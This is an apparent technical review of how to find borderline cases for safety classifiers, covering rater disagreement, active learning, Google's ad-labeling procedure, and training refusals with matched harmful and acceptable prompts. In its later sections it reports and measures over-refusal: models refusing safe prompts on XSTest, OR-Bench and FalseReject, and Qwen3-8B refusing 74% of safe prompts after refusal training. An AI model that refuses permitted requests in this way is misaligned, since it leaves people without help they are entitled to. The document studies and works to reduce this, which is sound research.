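A team with some labeled cases can look up the ones most similar to a new case. If those cases have mixed labels, the new case probably lies in what Chaudhuri and Dasgupta call the effective boundary.

The share of "unacceptable" labels among the neighbors estimates η only roughly. If 9 of 20 neighbors are labeled unacceptable, the true share could be from about 26% to 66%. Labels may be mixed because judges disagree about such cases, or because the representation groups together two kinds of request that any person could tell apart. Having several raters label the same neighbors shows which cause applies.

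XSTest, one of the data sets in Safety-Flag, contrasts safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, with similar prompts that are unsafe. Five of the six models caught all 100 unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged between 21% and 97% of the safe ones. A team that has labeled harmful requests can therefore expect to find many of its model's false refusals by searching for harmless requests that resemble them.

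This signal can't help with a request that has no close labeled neighbors. A program will still return the 20 nearest cases, however far away they are, and they may all have the same label.

### Predicting disagreement from the text

One could also train a model to predict disagreement directly, as Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) did in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, using three data sets of offensive, hateful and toxic language. Their models predicted from a text how widely its ratings would spread. The rank correlation between predicted and actual spread was between about 0.3 and 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Many texts had only four or five raters, so the measured spread is noisy and even an ideal predictor would fall short of 1.

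Training on the full spread of ratings hardly helped. A simpler model that predicted only the share of raters above the midpoint of the scale reached correlations of 0.34, 0.44 and 0.29 on the three data sets, compared with 0.39, 0.45 and 0.31 for the best of the other models.

Zhang and Çöltekin also defined an index of outright opposition:

index = 2 · min(P_low, P_high) · (1 − P_mid)

The three terms are the shares of raters at the low end, high end and middle of the scale. The index is 1 when half the raters choose each end. This happened with a joke about Donald Trump and fake news, which three raters called offensive and three did not. For texts with an index near 1, the models typically predicted about 0.4. The models could separate texts with some opposition from texts with none, but could not separate the most divisive texts from moderately divisive ones.

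Simple features of the text help even less. Nakamura and colleagues tested length, rare words, hedging, ambiguous pronouns, negation and errors such as typos. Only length predicted disagreement among the students, and none of the six predicted disagreement among the models. Their explanation is that a text is ambiguous relative to a particular rule. For example, whether a politician's routine thanks count as "emotive rhetoric" depends on how the instructions define the term, which these features don't measure.

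Zhang and Çöltekin's hate-speech data come from the same corpus that Wawer and Chudziak used, so the two approaches can be roughly compared. A small model trained on about 3,000 rated posts reached a rank correlation of 0.45. The panel of five prompted copies, which needed 200 rated posts to set its threshold, reached 0.44. Neither approach is clearly ahead, though the samples and the measures of disagreement differ.

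### How many cases go to review

Precision and recall determine how much work a signal creates:

cases to review = borderline cases × recall / precision

Suppose 500 of 10,000 requests are borderline. If the signal's values are normally distributed in both the borderline and the ordinary group, with the same spread, its AUC determines how many requests people must review to find a given share of the 500.

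| AUC | Reviews to find 250 | Precision | Reviews to find 400 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random choice) | 5,000 | 5% | 8,000 | 5% |
| 0.72 | about 2,200 | 11% | about 5,200 | 8% |
| 0.85 | about 930 | 27% | about 2,900 | 14% |
| 0.95 | about 350 | 72% | about 1,050 | 38% |

With an AUC of 0.72, as in the hate-speech study, finding half the borderline requests takes less than half as much reviewing as a random search, but finding four fifths of them means reviewing more than half of all traffic. Such a signal is good for collecting borderline examples but poor for ensuring that few are missed.

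Precision also depends on how common borderline cases are. In the hate-speech study, a quarter of the posts counted as contested. At that rate, the same signal would find half of the borderline cases with a precision of about 45% instead of 11%.

### When every model draws the line in the wrong place

All these signals work only if confidence drops, models disagree or decisions flip near the boundary. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) examines cases where none of these happens. The task was to decide whether a program could check a condition in a rule or whether checking it took judgment. A program can check whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is "adequate".

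Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B classified 832 conditions. They agreed almost perfectly on obvious ones, with a kappa of 0.92–0.99 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa fell to 0.20–0.50 on the 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokers. GPT-4o called 41 of those 231 conditions checkable, while Llama called 145 checkable.

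Rhodes says the models confidently contradict one another, but the instructions forbade hedging, so the firm answers don't show that the models were confident. The answer key for the regulations also came from a language model, although the four models disagreed about as much on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted.

On regulations, disagreement between models worked well as a warning. When all four models labeled a condition checkable, the label matched the answer key 97% of the time. Rewording also helped with some models. Opus changed its answer after neutral rewording on 33% of contested conditions and 5% of clear ones, but Llama changed its answer slightly more often on clear conditions than on contested ones.

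The warning failed on the rules of a working credit agent. Of the 73 conditions in those rules, 24 required judgment, and all four models wrongly classified 7 of these as checkable by a program. One rule forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. Checking this rule takes judgment because the agent itself fills in the consent field, so a program that reads the field would only confirm the agent's own account. The rule looks mechanical because it names a data field. Asking a model again doesn't expose such errors. In a small test with 20 conditions, the consistency of a model's repeated readings was no better than chance at separating conditions that require judgment from those a program can check.

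More detailed instructions can remove the disagreement that warns of an error without correcting the error. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and worked examples, the share of AI Act conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. But across both sets of regulations, only 58% of the newly unanimous answers were right. Nakamura and colleagues got a better result on one of their political science tasks. Clearer instructions raised agreement among the three students from 0.27 to 0.64 on a kappa-like scale and brought most recent models closer to the students. A team that rewrites its policy should therefore check the models' answers against people's, because agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right.

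Uncertainty about a known boundary is thus fairly predictable. In Hu's test, the half of the cases with the lowest confidence contained 62–84% of the errors, and panels of models identify contested texts much better than chance. A misplaced boundary is much harder to detect. The errors it causes may lie far from it, like the request in code words, and other models that misplace the boundary in the same way would make the same errors.

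An unforeseen kind of case causes the same problem. ShieldGemma, a moderation model whose policy covers four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items in Hu's comparison, including most of those from BeaverTails, which covers 14 types. To find such errors, people have to check a large random sample of the unflagged decisions. If one in a thousand of those decisions is wrong, they need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

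## Choosing which examples to label

The signals in the last section identify likely borderline cases, but a team that can label only a fixed number of cases must decide how many of them should be borderline. In active learning, the learner selects which cases people label. With clean labels and a simple boundary, this can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of a hundred or more. The reduction is much smaller when judges disagree, and a team that labels only cases near the boundary will miss some errors.

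### What a label near the boundary is worth

The rule in the earlier example blocks every case above an unknown threshold between 0 and 1. A team wants to locate the threshold to within 0.001.

If cases are chosen at random, the learner can set its threshold at the lowest case that people labeled unacceptable. This threshold is off by more than 0.001 only if no labeled case fell in the 0.001 just above the true threshold. With n random labels, the probability of that is 0.999^n, which drops below 5% at about 3,000 labels.

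Binary search first asks for the label of a case at 0.5, then of one at 0.75 if the first is acceptable or 0.25 if it is not. Each answer halves the interval in which the threshold can lie, so after ten labels the interval is 1/1,024 wide. Locating the threshold ten times more precisely takes about 30,000 random labels, but only three or four more steps of binary search. More generally, reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels or log(1/ε) chosen ones (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021, *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*).

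Labeling random cases becomes less useful as the learner improves. Once the learner has narrowed the threshold to an interval 0.002 wide, only one random case in 500 falls inside, and it could have predicted the other 499 labels. Binary search avoids requesting those labels, but it needs a large pool of unlabeled cases to choose from, which a filter's ordinary traffic usually supplies.

Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, extend the comparison to flat boundaries through the origin:

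random labels: order d/ε

chosen labels: order d·log(1/ε)

Here d is how many numbers describe each case, and ε is the share of future cases that the learner is allowed to get wrong. Both expressions leave out constants and smaller terms, including one for the small chance δ that the learner misses its target. With d = 100 and ε = 0.001, the expressions come to 100,000 and about 1,000 (using a base-2 logarithm).

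Balcan and Long's method works in rounds. The learner fits a boundary, asks for labels only within a band around it, refits, and narrows the band. If the current boundary is at an angle α to the true one, the two disagree on a share of cases roughly proportional to α. Balcan and Long prove that nearly all of this disagreement lies in a band whose width is also proportional to α, so a label from outside the band almost always confirms what the learner would have predicted. Each round needs on the order of d labels to halve the error, and ten rounds bring it to about 0.001.

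The proof assumes that cases follow a log-concave distribution, such as a bell curve or an even spread over a convex shape. Real traffic often comes in separate clusters, which don't fit this assumption. Many kinds of rule also offer no such saving in the worst case. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) recounts that the star number determines which kinds offer it. The star number is the size of the largest set of cases in which, starting from one rule, switching to another rule of the same kind can change the label of any single case without changing the rest.

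Rules that block an interval have an infinite star number. Adding a tiny interval to a rule that blocks nothing can flip any one case, so a label for one case gives no information about the next. Flat boundaries in three or more dimensions also have an infinite star number, which is why Balcan and Long need their assumption about the distribution. Only a fairly limited family of rules has a finite star number. More rules seem easy to learn when the learner, like a language model, can write its own cases instead of choosing from a pool.

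### How disagreement shrinks the saving

Binary search fails if a single answer is wrong, so when judges disagree, the team has to ask several of them each question. If every case splits the judges 75/25, one way or the other, a majority of 23 independent answers is wrong about 0.5% of the time. A 95% chance of getting all ten questions right therefore takes 230 labels, which is still far fewer than 3,000.

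The saving is harder to keep when opinion shifts gradually. In the earlier example with divided judges, the share who call a case unacceptable rises steadily from 0 to 1 between severities 0.4 and 0.6. At a distance of 0.001 from the boundary, the label margin is only 0.005, and a 95% reliable majority requires about 27,000 answers to a single question. That precision isn't worth the extra answers, because misplacing the threshold by 0.02 adds only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, and a question at that distance requires about 65 answers.

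Locatelli and colleagues work out how fast a learner can locate a curved boundary under their condition on κ, which describes how flat opinion is near the boundary. In two dimensions, if the boundary's slope is limited, the distance between the estimated and true boundaries after n labels shrinks like n^(−1/(2κ−1)), apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.01 of the true boundary takes 100 labels if opinion jumps there (κ = 1) and a million if it changes at a steady slope (κ = 2).

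Kpotufe and colleagues prove that the rate advantage of choosing which examples to label disappears under some margin conditions. When η is smooth, cases are spread nearly evenly, and the Tsybakov condition ignores exact ties among judges, no method of choosing examples improves on the worst-case rate for labeling random ones. If the condition also counts ties, choosing examples keeps its advantage.

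The proof divides the space of cases into small cells. In some cells the judges are evenly split, and in others they lean slightly one way. The learner isn't told which cells are tied, so it has to use as many labels on a tied cell as on one with a slight lean, even though either decision is equally good in a tie.

The table applies their formulas to cases described by two numbers, with α = 1 and β = 1 as in the earlier table of rates. It gives the number of labels needed to come within one percentage point of the best possible rule's error rate, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

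| How cases are spread | Ties among judges | Random labels | Chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly evenly | none | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Nearly evenly | possible | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Unevenly | possible | 100,000 | 10,000 |

In the last row, random labels may miss sparse stretches of the boundary, while a learner that chooses which examples to label can cover it evenly. The middle row is a worst case. If ties make up only 1% of cases, the upper bound for chosen labels falls back to roughly 1,000. The theorem concerns only rates, so choosing examples could still save a constant factor.

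*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) gives a more favorable result for rules of limited flexibility. However noisy the labels are, choosing which examples to label reduces the main term in the number of labels needed. That term is proportional to the number needed with random examples multiplied by the best available rule's error rate. If that rule errs on 5% of cases, choosing examples can reduce the number of labels to about a twentieth, ignoring constants. If it errs on 40%, the reduction is much smaller.

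Hanneke's result doesn't restore the logarithmic rate. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy describe a single common case on which judges split ½ + ε to ½ − ε. Any learner needs on the order of 1/ε² labels to find out which side has the majority. They also cite a 2006 result by Kääriäinen that the same limit applies when the learner cannot represent the correct rule, even if the labels are perfectly consistent.

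Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's remedy is to let the learner abstain on near-ties. If the penalty for abstaining is slightly smaller than the penalty for a random guess, the number of labels again grows only like the square of log(1/ε) for simple rules such as thresholds. But their bound includes a factor of 1/p², where p is the difference between the two penalties, so it grows quickly as the penalties get closer. If the penalty for a random guess is 0.50, that factor is 100 when the penalty for abstaining is 0.40 and 10,000 when it is 0.49.

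### Google's procedure for unsafe advertisements

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google Ads chooses cases for experts to label, a process that can start from hundreds of billions of ads.

1. **First labels.** A language model that has had no training on the task reads a description of, say, clickbait and labels every ad "clickbait" or "benign". Less than 1% of real ads are clickbait, and the model misses many of them.
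2. **Clustering.** A program groups the ads labeled clickbait by similarity and does the same separately for those labeled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two.
3. **Pairs.** In each overlap, the program finds the ads that are closest together but have opposite labels. If there are too many pairs for the experts, it prefers those that cover more of the space.
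4. **Expert review.** Human experts label the chosen ads.
5. **Retraining.** The program splits the expert labels at random into a set for further training and a set for evaluation, trains the model on the first, and starts again with the improved model.
6. **Stopping.** The rounds end when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when its agreement stops improving.

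The third step combines closeness to the boundary with variety. Unlike sorting by the model's score, it can find inconsistent decisions even where the model is confident.

Krause and Chang tested the process on two tasks with two small models, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion). For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. The agreement scores below are Cohen's kappa.

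| | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8B model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model, chosen expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25B model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25B model, chosen expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Chosen ads for training / evaluation | about 400 / 250 | about 250 / 150 |

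The larger model improved by 55–65% with fewer than 500 training examples. If the model and the experts each flagged 40% of the evaluation ads, a rise in kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 would mean that their agreement rose from 69% to 79% of those ads. Two experts would agree on 91%.

The smaller model gained essentially nothing on either task, although it matched its earlier performance with far fewer labels. No model reached the experts' level, and all of them stopped improving after five or six rounds. Krause and Chang report that Google's production systems, which use larger models, have maintained or improved their quality with up to 10,000 times less training data, but they give no agreement scores for those systems.

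This is strong evidence that a few hundred good labels can replace 100,000 poor ones. It is weaker evidence for choosing cases near the boundary, because two other things changed along with the selection. Experts replaced crowdworkers, and the share of unsafe examples rose from about 5% to 40%. A fourth group of models, trained on a few hundred randomly chosen ads with expert labels, would have helped separate these effects.

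Krause and Chang found that experts must agree with a kappa above 0.8 before chosen labels reliably beat crowd labels, though the harder task improved at a kappa of 0.78. The evaluation ads came from the confusing pairs, so the scores measure performance on hard cases rather than ordinary traffic.

### Where labeling near the boundary goes wrong

**Labeling some uncertain cases teaches the learner nothing useful.** A learner that requests labels for the cases it is least sure of will keep choosing garbled text and questions that split the judges evenly. The 2022 paper *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* calls this "noise-seeking" behavior and avoids it with a learner that abstains only where the true labels are close to 50/50.

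Google researchers had a related problem with ads that are offensive only alongside certain searches. An ad for a "Night Out Dress" is harmless by itself but inappropriate for someone looking for an eight-year-old's graduation dress. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters disagreed about borderline pairs of searches and ads, which made the training labels inconsistent. Repeating the few offensive examples during training often amplified the bad labels, and deeper networks often became more confident in their mistakes. When the first few reviewers disagree about a case, it is therefore better to treat it as a question about the policy, like the contested labels discussed earlier.

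**Near-duplicates use up the labeling budget.** If one advertiser posts 60 versions of an ad that scores close to the threshold, a program that picks the 60 most uncertain ads may choose all of them, and people will answer the same question 60 times. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's earlier system for reviewing ads with language models, which removed duplicates, grouped similar ads and reviewed one representative of each group. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents an algorithm that selects for both variety and usefulness, with a guarantee on the quality of the selection.

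Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *From Selection to Generation*, a survey of active learning with language models, sort the standard methods into those that seek uncertainty, those that seek variety and those that combine them. A benchmark comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) shows what each adds:

| How the learner chose cases | Accuracy a quarter of the way through | Three quarters | At the end |
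|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.9% | 60.4% | 61.9% |
| Smallest margin | 54.8% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Variety (Coreset) | 54.9% | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Uncertainty and variety (BADGE) | 55.8% | 63.1% | 64.6% |

The margin method came within 0.1 points of random selection's final accuracy after three quarters of the run, so it saved about a quarter of the labels. The combined method saved somewhat more than a third. These savings are worthwhile but far smaller than the hundredfold reductions in the theory.

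**Early uncertainty scores may mean little.** A new classification layer added to a language model starts with random weights, so its first predictions may also be random. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) calls this a cold start and tries a "warm" alternative, in which the first pass of training uses a random half of the data.

Difficult examples can also be the wrong ones to label first. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied which labeled examples to keep when shrinking a training set. They briefly trained a perceptron, measured each example's margin, kept part of the set and trained a new perceptron on it. Keeping the hardest examples, those with the smallest margins, worked best when data was plentiful. When data was scarce, it did worse than keeping examples at random, and keeping the easiest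 examples worked best. They found the same reversal with an image classifier. Hard examples help only after the learner knows roughly where the boundary lies, which it can learn from easy ones.

A modern language model given the policy can already estimate where the boundary lies, so Google could choose examples near it from the start, without any human labels. A new classifier trained on a few hundred examples usually can't estimate the boundary well enough to do this.

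**Some errors are far from the current boundary.** Google's procedure may label an unsafe ad in an unfamiliar style "benign", along with everything around it, so the ad never forms part of a pair and no expert sees it. Scoring cases by uncertainty has the same weakness.

Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of a rule that blocks an unknown interval between 0 and 1. Until the learner finds a case inside the interval, every label it receives is "acceptable", and finding one can take on the order of 1/ε labels. After that, binary search finds both ends of the interval with about log(1/ε) more.

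This first step takes many labels when a harm is rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm content in 0.04% of sampled prompts to OpenAI's models and threatening hate speech in 0.017%. At those rates, a thousand randomly chosen prompts would have a 33% chance of including any self-harm content and a 16% chance of including any threatening hate speech.

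OpenAI's moderation system therefore chose cases in three parallel streams: random cases, cases that scored above a threshold for a harmful category, and cases that scored closest to 0.5. This found up to 22 times as many undesired examples of rare kinds as random sampling did. Even at that rate, a thousand labels would yield only about nine examples of self-harm. OpenAI also had GPT-3 write examples for categories that rarely appeared in traffic. A moderate number helped, but adding twice as many machine-written examples as real ones, without checking their labels, made the model worse.

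Beygelzimer and colleagues recommend having people search for examples. A web search quickly turns up hate speech, and an editor may notice a clear case that got past the filter. The most useful examples are clear cases, far from the boundary, that every rule the learner is still considering gets wrong. The learner may learn little about other cases from an example right at the boundary. If harmful content forms k separate intervals, their algorithm needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, or about 15 for five intervals and ε = 0.001.

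Finding an example can also take far fewer labels than learning the whole boundary. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) proves that for some problems, finding an example takes one label, while learning the boundary takes on the order of d labels.

Kumar and colleagues used known offensive ads to find more. They linked ads with similar images or landing pages, spread the label "offensive" along the links, and drew borderline examples from the ads it reached. They sampled ads that existing filters had rejected as well as ads that users had seen, since a model trained only on ads that users had seen would never learn what the filters were catching. In a live test, the finished system showed over 80% fewer offensive pairs than the old one, with the same rate of false positives. But the new system also had a new model and millions of machine-made labels, so we don't know how much of the improvement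 came from the search method.

**The error rate on chosen cases is a biased estimate of the error rate in traffic.** Balcan and Long point out that examples picked near a boundary are not independent draws from the original source, so they distort error rates just as a hand-picked test set does. If the team recorded each case's probability of selection, it can correct for this by weighting each case by one over that probability, but weighting can't account for cases that had no chance of being selected.

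*Active Learning* (2020) notes that training a classifier to error ε takes a different number of labels from guaranteeing that it has reached ε. In the threshold example, ten answers are enough to find the boundary. But if the team isn't certain that there is only one threshold, confirming an error rate below 0.1% still takes about 3,000 random checks, as in the last section.

### A plan for 1,000 labels

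The following plan suits a team building a content classifier for a policy it has already written. One label means one reviewer's decision on one case. The proportions are a judgment based on the evidence above, since no theorem determines them.

| Labels | Which cases | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Random traffic | First training set |
| 150 | Rare harms found by searching | First training set |
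| 400 | Borderline, in five rounds of 80 | Further training |
| 300 | Random traffic | Testing only |
| 50 | Rare harms found by searching | Testing only |

Labeling should start with the 250 training labels set aside for random and rare cases. The random cases show a new classifier roughly what ordinary traffic looks like. The rare ones provide a first example of each harm, which would be expensive to wait for. Reviewers should look for unusual wording, other languages and requests that past filters let through, and include some harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones.

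**The team uses 400 labels on borderline cases, in five rounds of 80.** In each round, it ranks unlabeled cases by the uncertainty signals from the last section, removes near-duplicates, and labels 60 cases from as many different clusters as it can. It uses the other 20 labels for second opinions from a different reviewer. After five rounds, the team has 300 new cases and 100 second opinions, which is enough to estimate roughly whether the reviewers agree well enough for the labels to be useful. If their kappa is well below 0.8, the team should clarify the policy before collecting more labels.

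The team should set aside 300 random cases for testing at the start and never train on them, because training on them would make the test unfair. If the classifier gets 5% of these cases wrong, its true error rate is probably between about 3% and 8%.

**Holding out 50 rare harmful cases for testing also helps.** If 1% of traffic is unacceptable, the 300 random cases will contain about three unacceptable ones, too few to estimate how often the classifier misses harms. If it misses 5 of the 50 known harms, its miss rate on similar harms is probably between 3% and 22%. That range doesn't cover kinds of harm that nobody thought to search for.

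The team should change the split as results come in, as OpenAI did with its three streams. If the classifier's errors on random cases lie far from its threshold, the team should use the labels left for borderline cases to search for similar errors instead. If two rounds of borderline labels don't improve results on either test set, more of them probably won't help, but a larger model or more context for each case might. A team that starts with a strong language model can move most of the first 100 random labels to borderline cases, because the model can already make the rough distinctions that those random labels would teach.

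## Training refusals with examples from both sides of the line

A team that trains a chatbot to refuse usually starts by collecting harmful prompts and pairing each one with a refusal. A model trained only on these pairs also learns to refuse many acceptable prompts. Adding acceptable prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones removes most of these false refusals near the line, but the model then refuses somewhat fewer harmful prompts.

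### Why harmful examples alone spread refusal

After the earlier perceptron missed the request for step-by-step gas instructions, its weights were (2, 1). They give the curious question about household chemicals, at (2, −1.6), a score of 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, so the perceptron refuses it. If the training data contain only harmful requests, nothing penalizes this false refusal, and a rule that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

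Suppose the training data also include the curious question, labeled acceptable. The perceptron subtracts it, and the weights become (2, 1) − (2, −1.6) = (0, 2.6). Both requests use the same hazardous vocabulary, so the weight on vocabulary cancels and only the weight on the writer's purpose remains. The request in code words, at (−3, 0.5), now scores 1.3 instead of −5.5, so it is correctly classified as one to refuse. Two closely matched prompts like these, one to refuse and one to answer, form a boundary pair. Real pairs never match this exactly, so the cancellation is only partial.

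Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, describe a similar effect in language models. A training example changes the model's weights according to its gradient, a list showing how the example's loss responds to each weight. Refusals are repetitive, so the gradients from harmful prompts point in similar directions and add up. Chen and colleagues measure a model's preference for refusing an acceptable prompt x as

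m(x) = log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x)

A small training step on harmful prompts changes this preference by about

η · ⟨g_refuse − g_help, ḡ⟩

η is the step size, and ḡ is the average gradient from the harmful prompts. g_refuse and g_help are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse x and to answer it, and the brackets measure how far two gradients point the same way. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, when x was acceptable but sounded risky, the harmful gradients overlapped more with g_refuse than with g_help. Each step on harmful prompts therefore tends to make the model more likely to refuse x. The overlap with harmful prompts was much smaller for plainly harmless prompts.

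### Tests made of harmless lookalikes

Hu's benchmark draws on the safe prompts and unsafe lookalikes in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). *XSTest* has 250 safe prompts of ten kinds and 200 unsafe prompts, which change a safe prompt as little as possible. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts in which a safe context, such as a video game, made a violent phrase harmless. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

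The unsafe contrast prompts are there to catch models that answer everything. Without safety instructions, Mistral-7B fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe prompts.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested more prompts by automating the writing. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each into five that should be safe but sound dangerous. Three other models then voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had rejected. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

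In August 2026, Jordan ran six newer models on these tests (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The table gives the share of prompts each model refused. FalseReject is a newer set of acceptable prompts, and StrongREJECT is a set of harmful ones.

| Model | XSTest (safe) | OR-Bench hard subset | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
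| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |

XSTest is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes these models. The old trade-off still appears on the harder sets. The rank correlation between the second and last columns is 0.93, although Gemini 3 Flash comes close to the best result in both.

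The table counts only refusals that the model wrote. A separate classifier blocked Opus 5 on another 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts, so a user would have seen a refusal on 23.6% of them. Retraining the model would have fixed only about a quarter of those refusals.

Some refusals on the hard subset may also be correct. Cui and colleagues' error rates imply that up to 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts, or about 1,440, could be harmful. Models are more likely to reject harmful prompts, so the hard subset probably contains a higher proportion of them than the full set.

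A developer's own test can give a very different figure. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports false refusal rates of 0.09% for Opus 5 and zero for Fable 5.1 on sensitive but acceptable requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. But a low average doesn't rule out frequent refusals in one subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, refused 55 of 60 attempts at biology questions that the study classed as benign. The 60 attempts covered only 12 prompts, each tried five times.

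### A line inside one topic

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse some requests about a topic and answer the rest. Their example is a civics tutor that should explain an election but refuse to write propaganda about it. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model that at first refused only 9.47% of the political prompts it should have refused.

1. **Harmful prompts.** A program divided politics into subtopics and specific points, then wrote requests in the voices of 38 personas. It varied the length from two words to more than 15, because uncontrolled generation favored short prompts.
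2. **Refusals.** Qwen3-8B wrote its own refusals while following an added instruction to refuse. WildGuard, a model that detects refusals, checked each reply. After one attempt, 8,009 of 40,293 prompts (19.88%) had no usable refusal.
3. **Repair.** One method, Graft, attached a general refusal borrowed from another prompt. The other, Escalate, tried the same prompt again with stronger instructions, which left only 79 failures (0.20%).
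4. **Boundary pairs.** A generator turned each harmful prompt into a harmful paraphrase and an acceptable counterpart on the same subject.
5. **Training.** The harmful and acceptable prompts went through different losses, the quantities that training reduces.

Discarding the failures in step 2 would remove the prompts that the model is least willing to refuse, which may be the ones it most needs to train on. But López-Ávila and colleagues don't rank the repair methods, so the evidence that repair produces a better model is weak.

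For a harmful prompt x with refusal y, the loss is the usual cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), which falls as the refusal becomes more likely. For an acceptable prompt, it is the forward KL divergence from the original model. At each token this equals

Σ_v p₀(v) · log( p₀(v) / p(v) )

where p₀(v) is the original model's probability for token v and p(v) is the new one. The loss is zero if the two models agree. Suppose the original model opens with a refusal 2% of the time and training has raised that to 50%. Treating the opening as a choice between refusing and answering, the loss is about 0.60 (with natural logarithms), and it shrinks as the model returns toward 2%. This only preserves what the original model did. It suited Qwen3-8B, which falsely refused just 2% of XSTest's safe prompts, but it would also preserve the false refusals of a model that began with many.

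When Escalate repaired Qwen3-8B with refusals alone, the model came to refuse 84.75% of the harmful political prompts. It also refused 185 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (74%), up from 5. On three broader tests, unsafe replies fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. A model that refuses almost everything would get the same score, so this drop doesn't establish a large gain in safety from training on politics alone.

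Adding acceptable prompts to the training data helps, and the source of their answers may also matter. In a separate comparison, training Qwen3-8B on its own verified answers instead of another model's reduced false refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%.

### What the boundary pairs changed

López-Ávila and colleagues then added the acceptable halves of about 5,000 boundary pairs to a training set of refusals from single attempts. They tested the result on 1,539 new pairs. The published rates correspond to these counts:

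| | Without boundary data | With boundary data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals among 1,539 acceptable prompts | 507 | 64 | −443 |
| Missed harms among 1,539 harmful prompts | 125 | 189 | +64 |

If both kinds of prompt are equally common, the change is worthwhile only if one missed harm is less bad than about seven false refusals (443/64 ≈ 6.9). Traffic is seldom so balanced. If there are ten acceptable requests near the line for every harmful one, the change prevents about 69 false refusals for each extra missed harm, assuming the same rates.

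Raising the threshold of the model trained without boundary data would also have reduced false refusals, but the model would have missed many more harms. If both kinds of prompt have normally distributed scores with the same spread, a threshold high enough to leave only 64 false refusals would have led that model to miss about 700 harms instead of 189. Under the same assumption, the results imply an AUC of about 0.90 without boundary data and about 0.98 with it, so the model became better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

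The improvement is limited to prompts near the line. In a longer run that already included 5,000 general acceptable prompts, Qwen3-8B still falsely refused 53% of the acceptable boundary prompts. Adding 5,000 boundary prompts cut that to 4.6% but left false refusals on XSTest at 13.2%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same addition reduced false refusals near the line from 82% to 29%, while those on XSTest rose from 18.0% to 19.2%.

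To reduce the kind of false refusals that XSTest measures, López-Ávila and colleagues made 11,955 other acceptable prompts that merely sound dangerous. Training on these prompts reduced false refusals on XSTest. But ten of the prompts' 18 types match XSTest's own ten, so XSTest isn't an independent test of that data.

The fall in false refusals near the line is too large to be chance, but the break-even figure of seven false refusals is uncertain. The boundary data lowered the refusal rate on harmful boundary prompts by only 4.2 percentage points, and repeating three training recipes with a different random seed changed that rate by up to 3.1 points. In the longer runs, the break-even figure was about 17 false refusals for Qwen3-8B and 12 for the second model.

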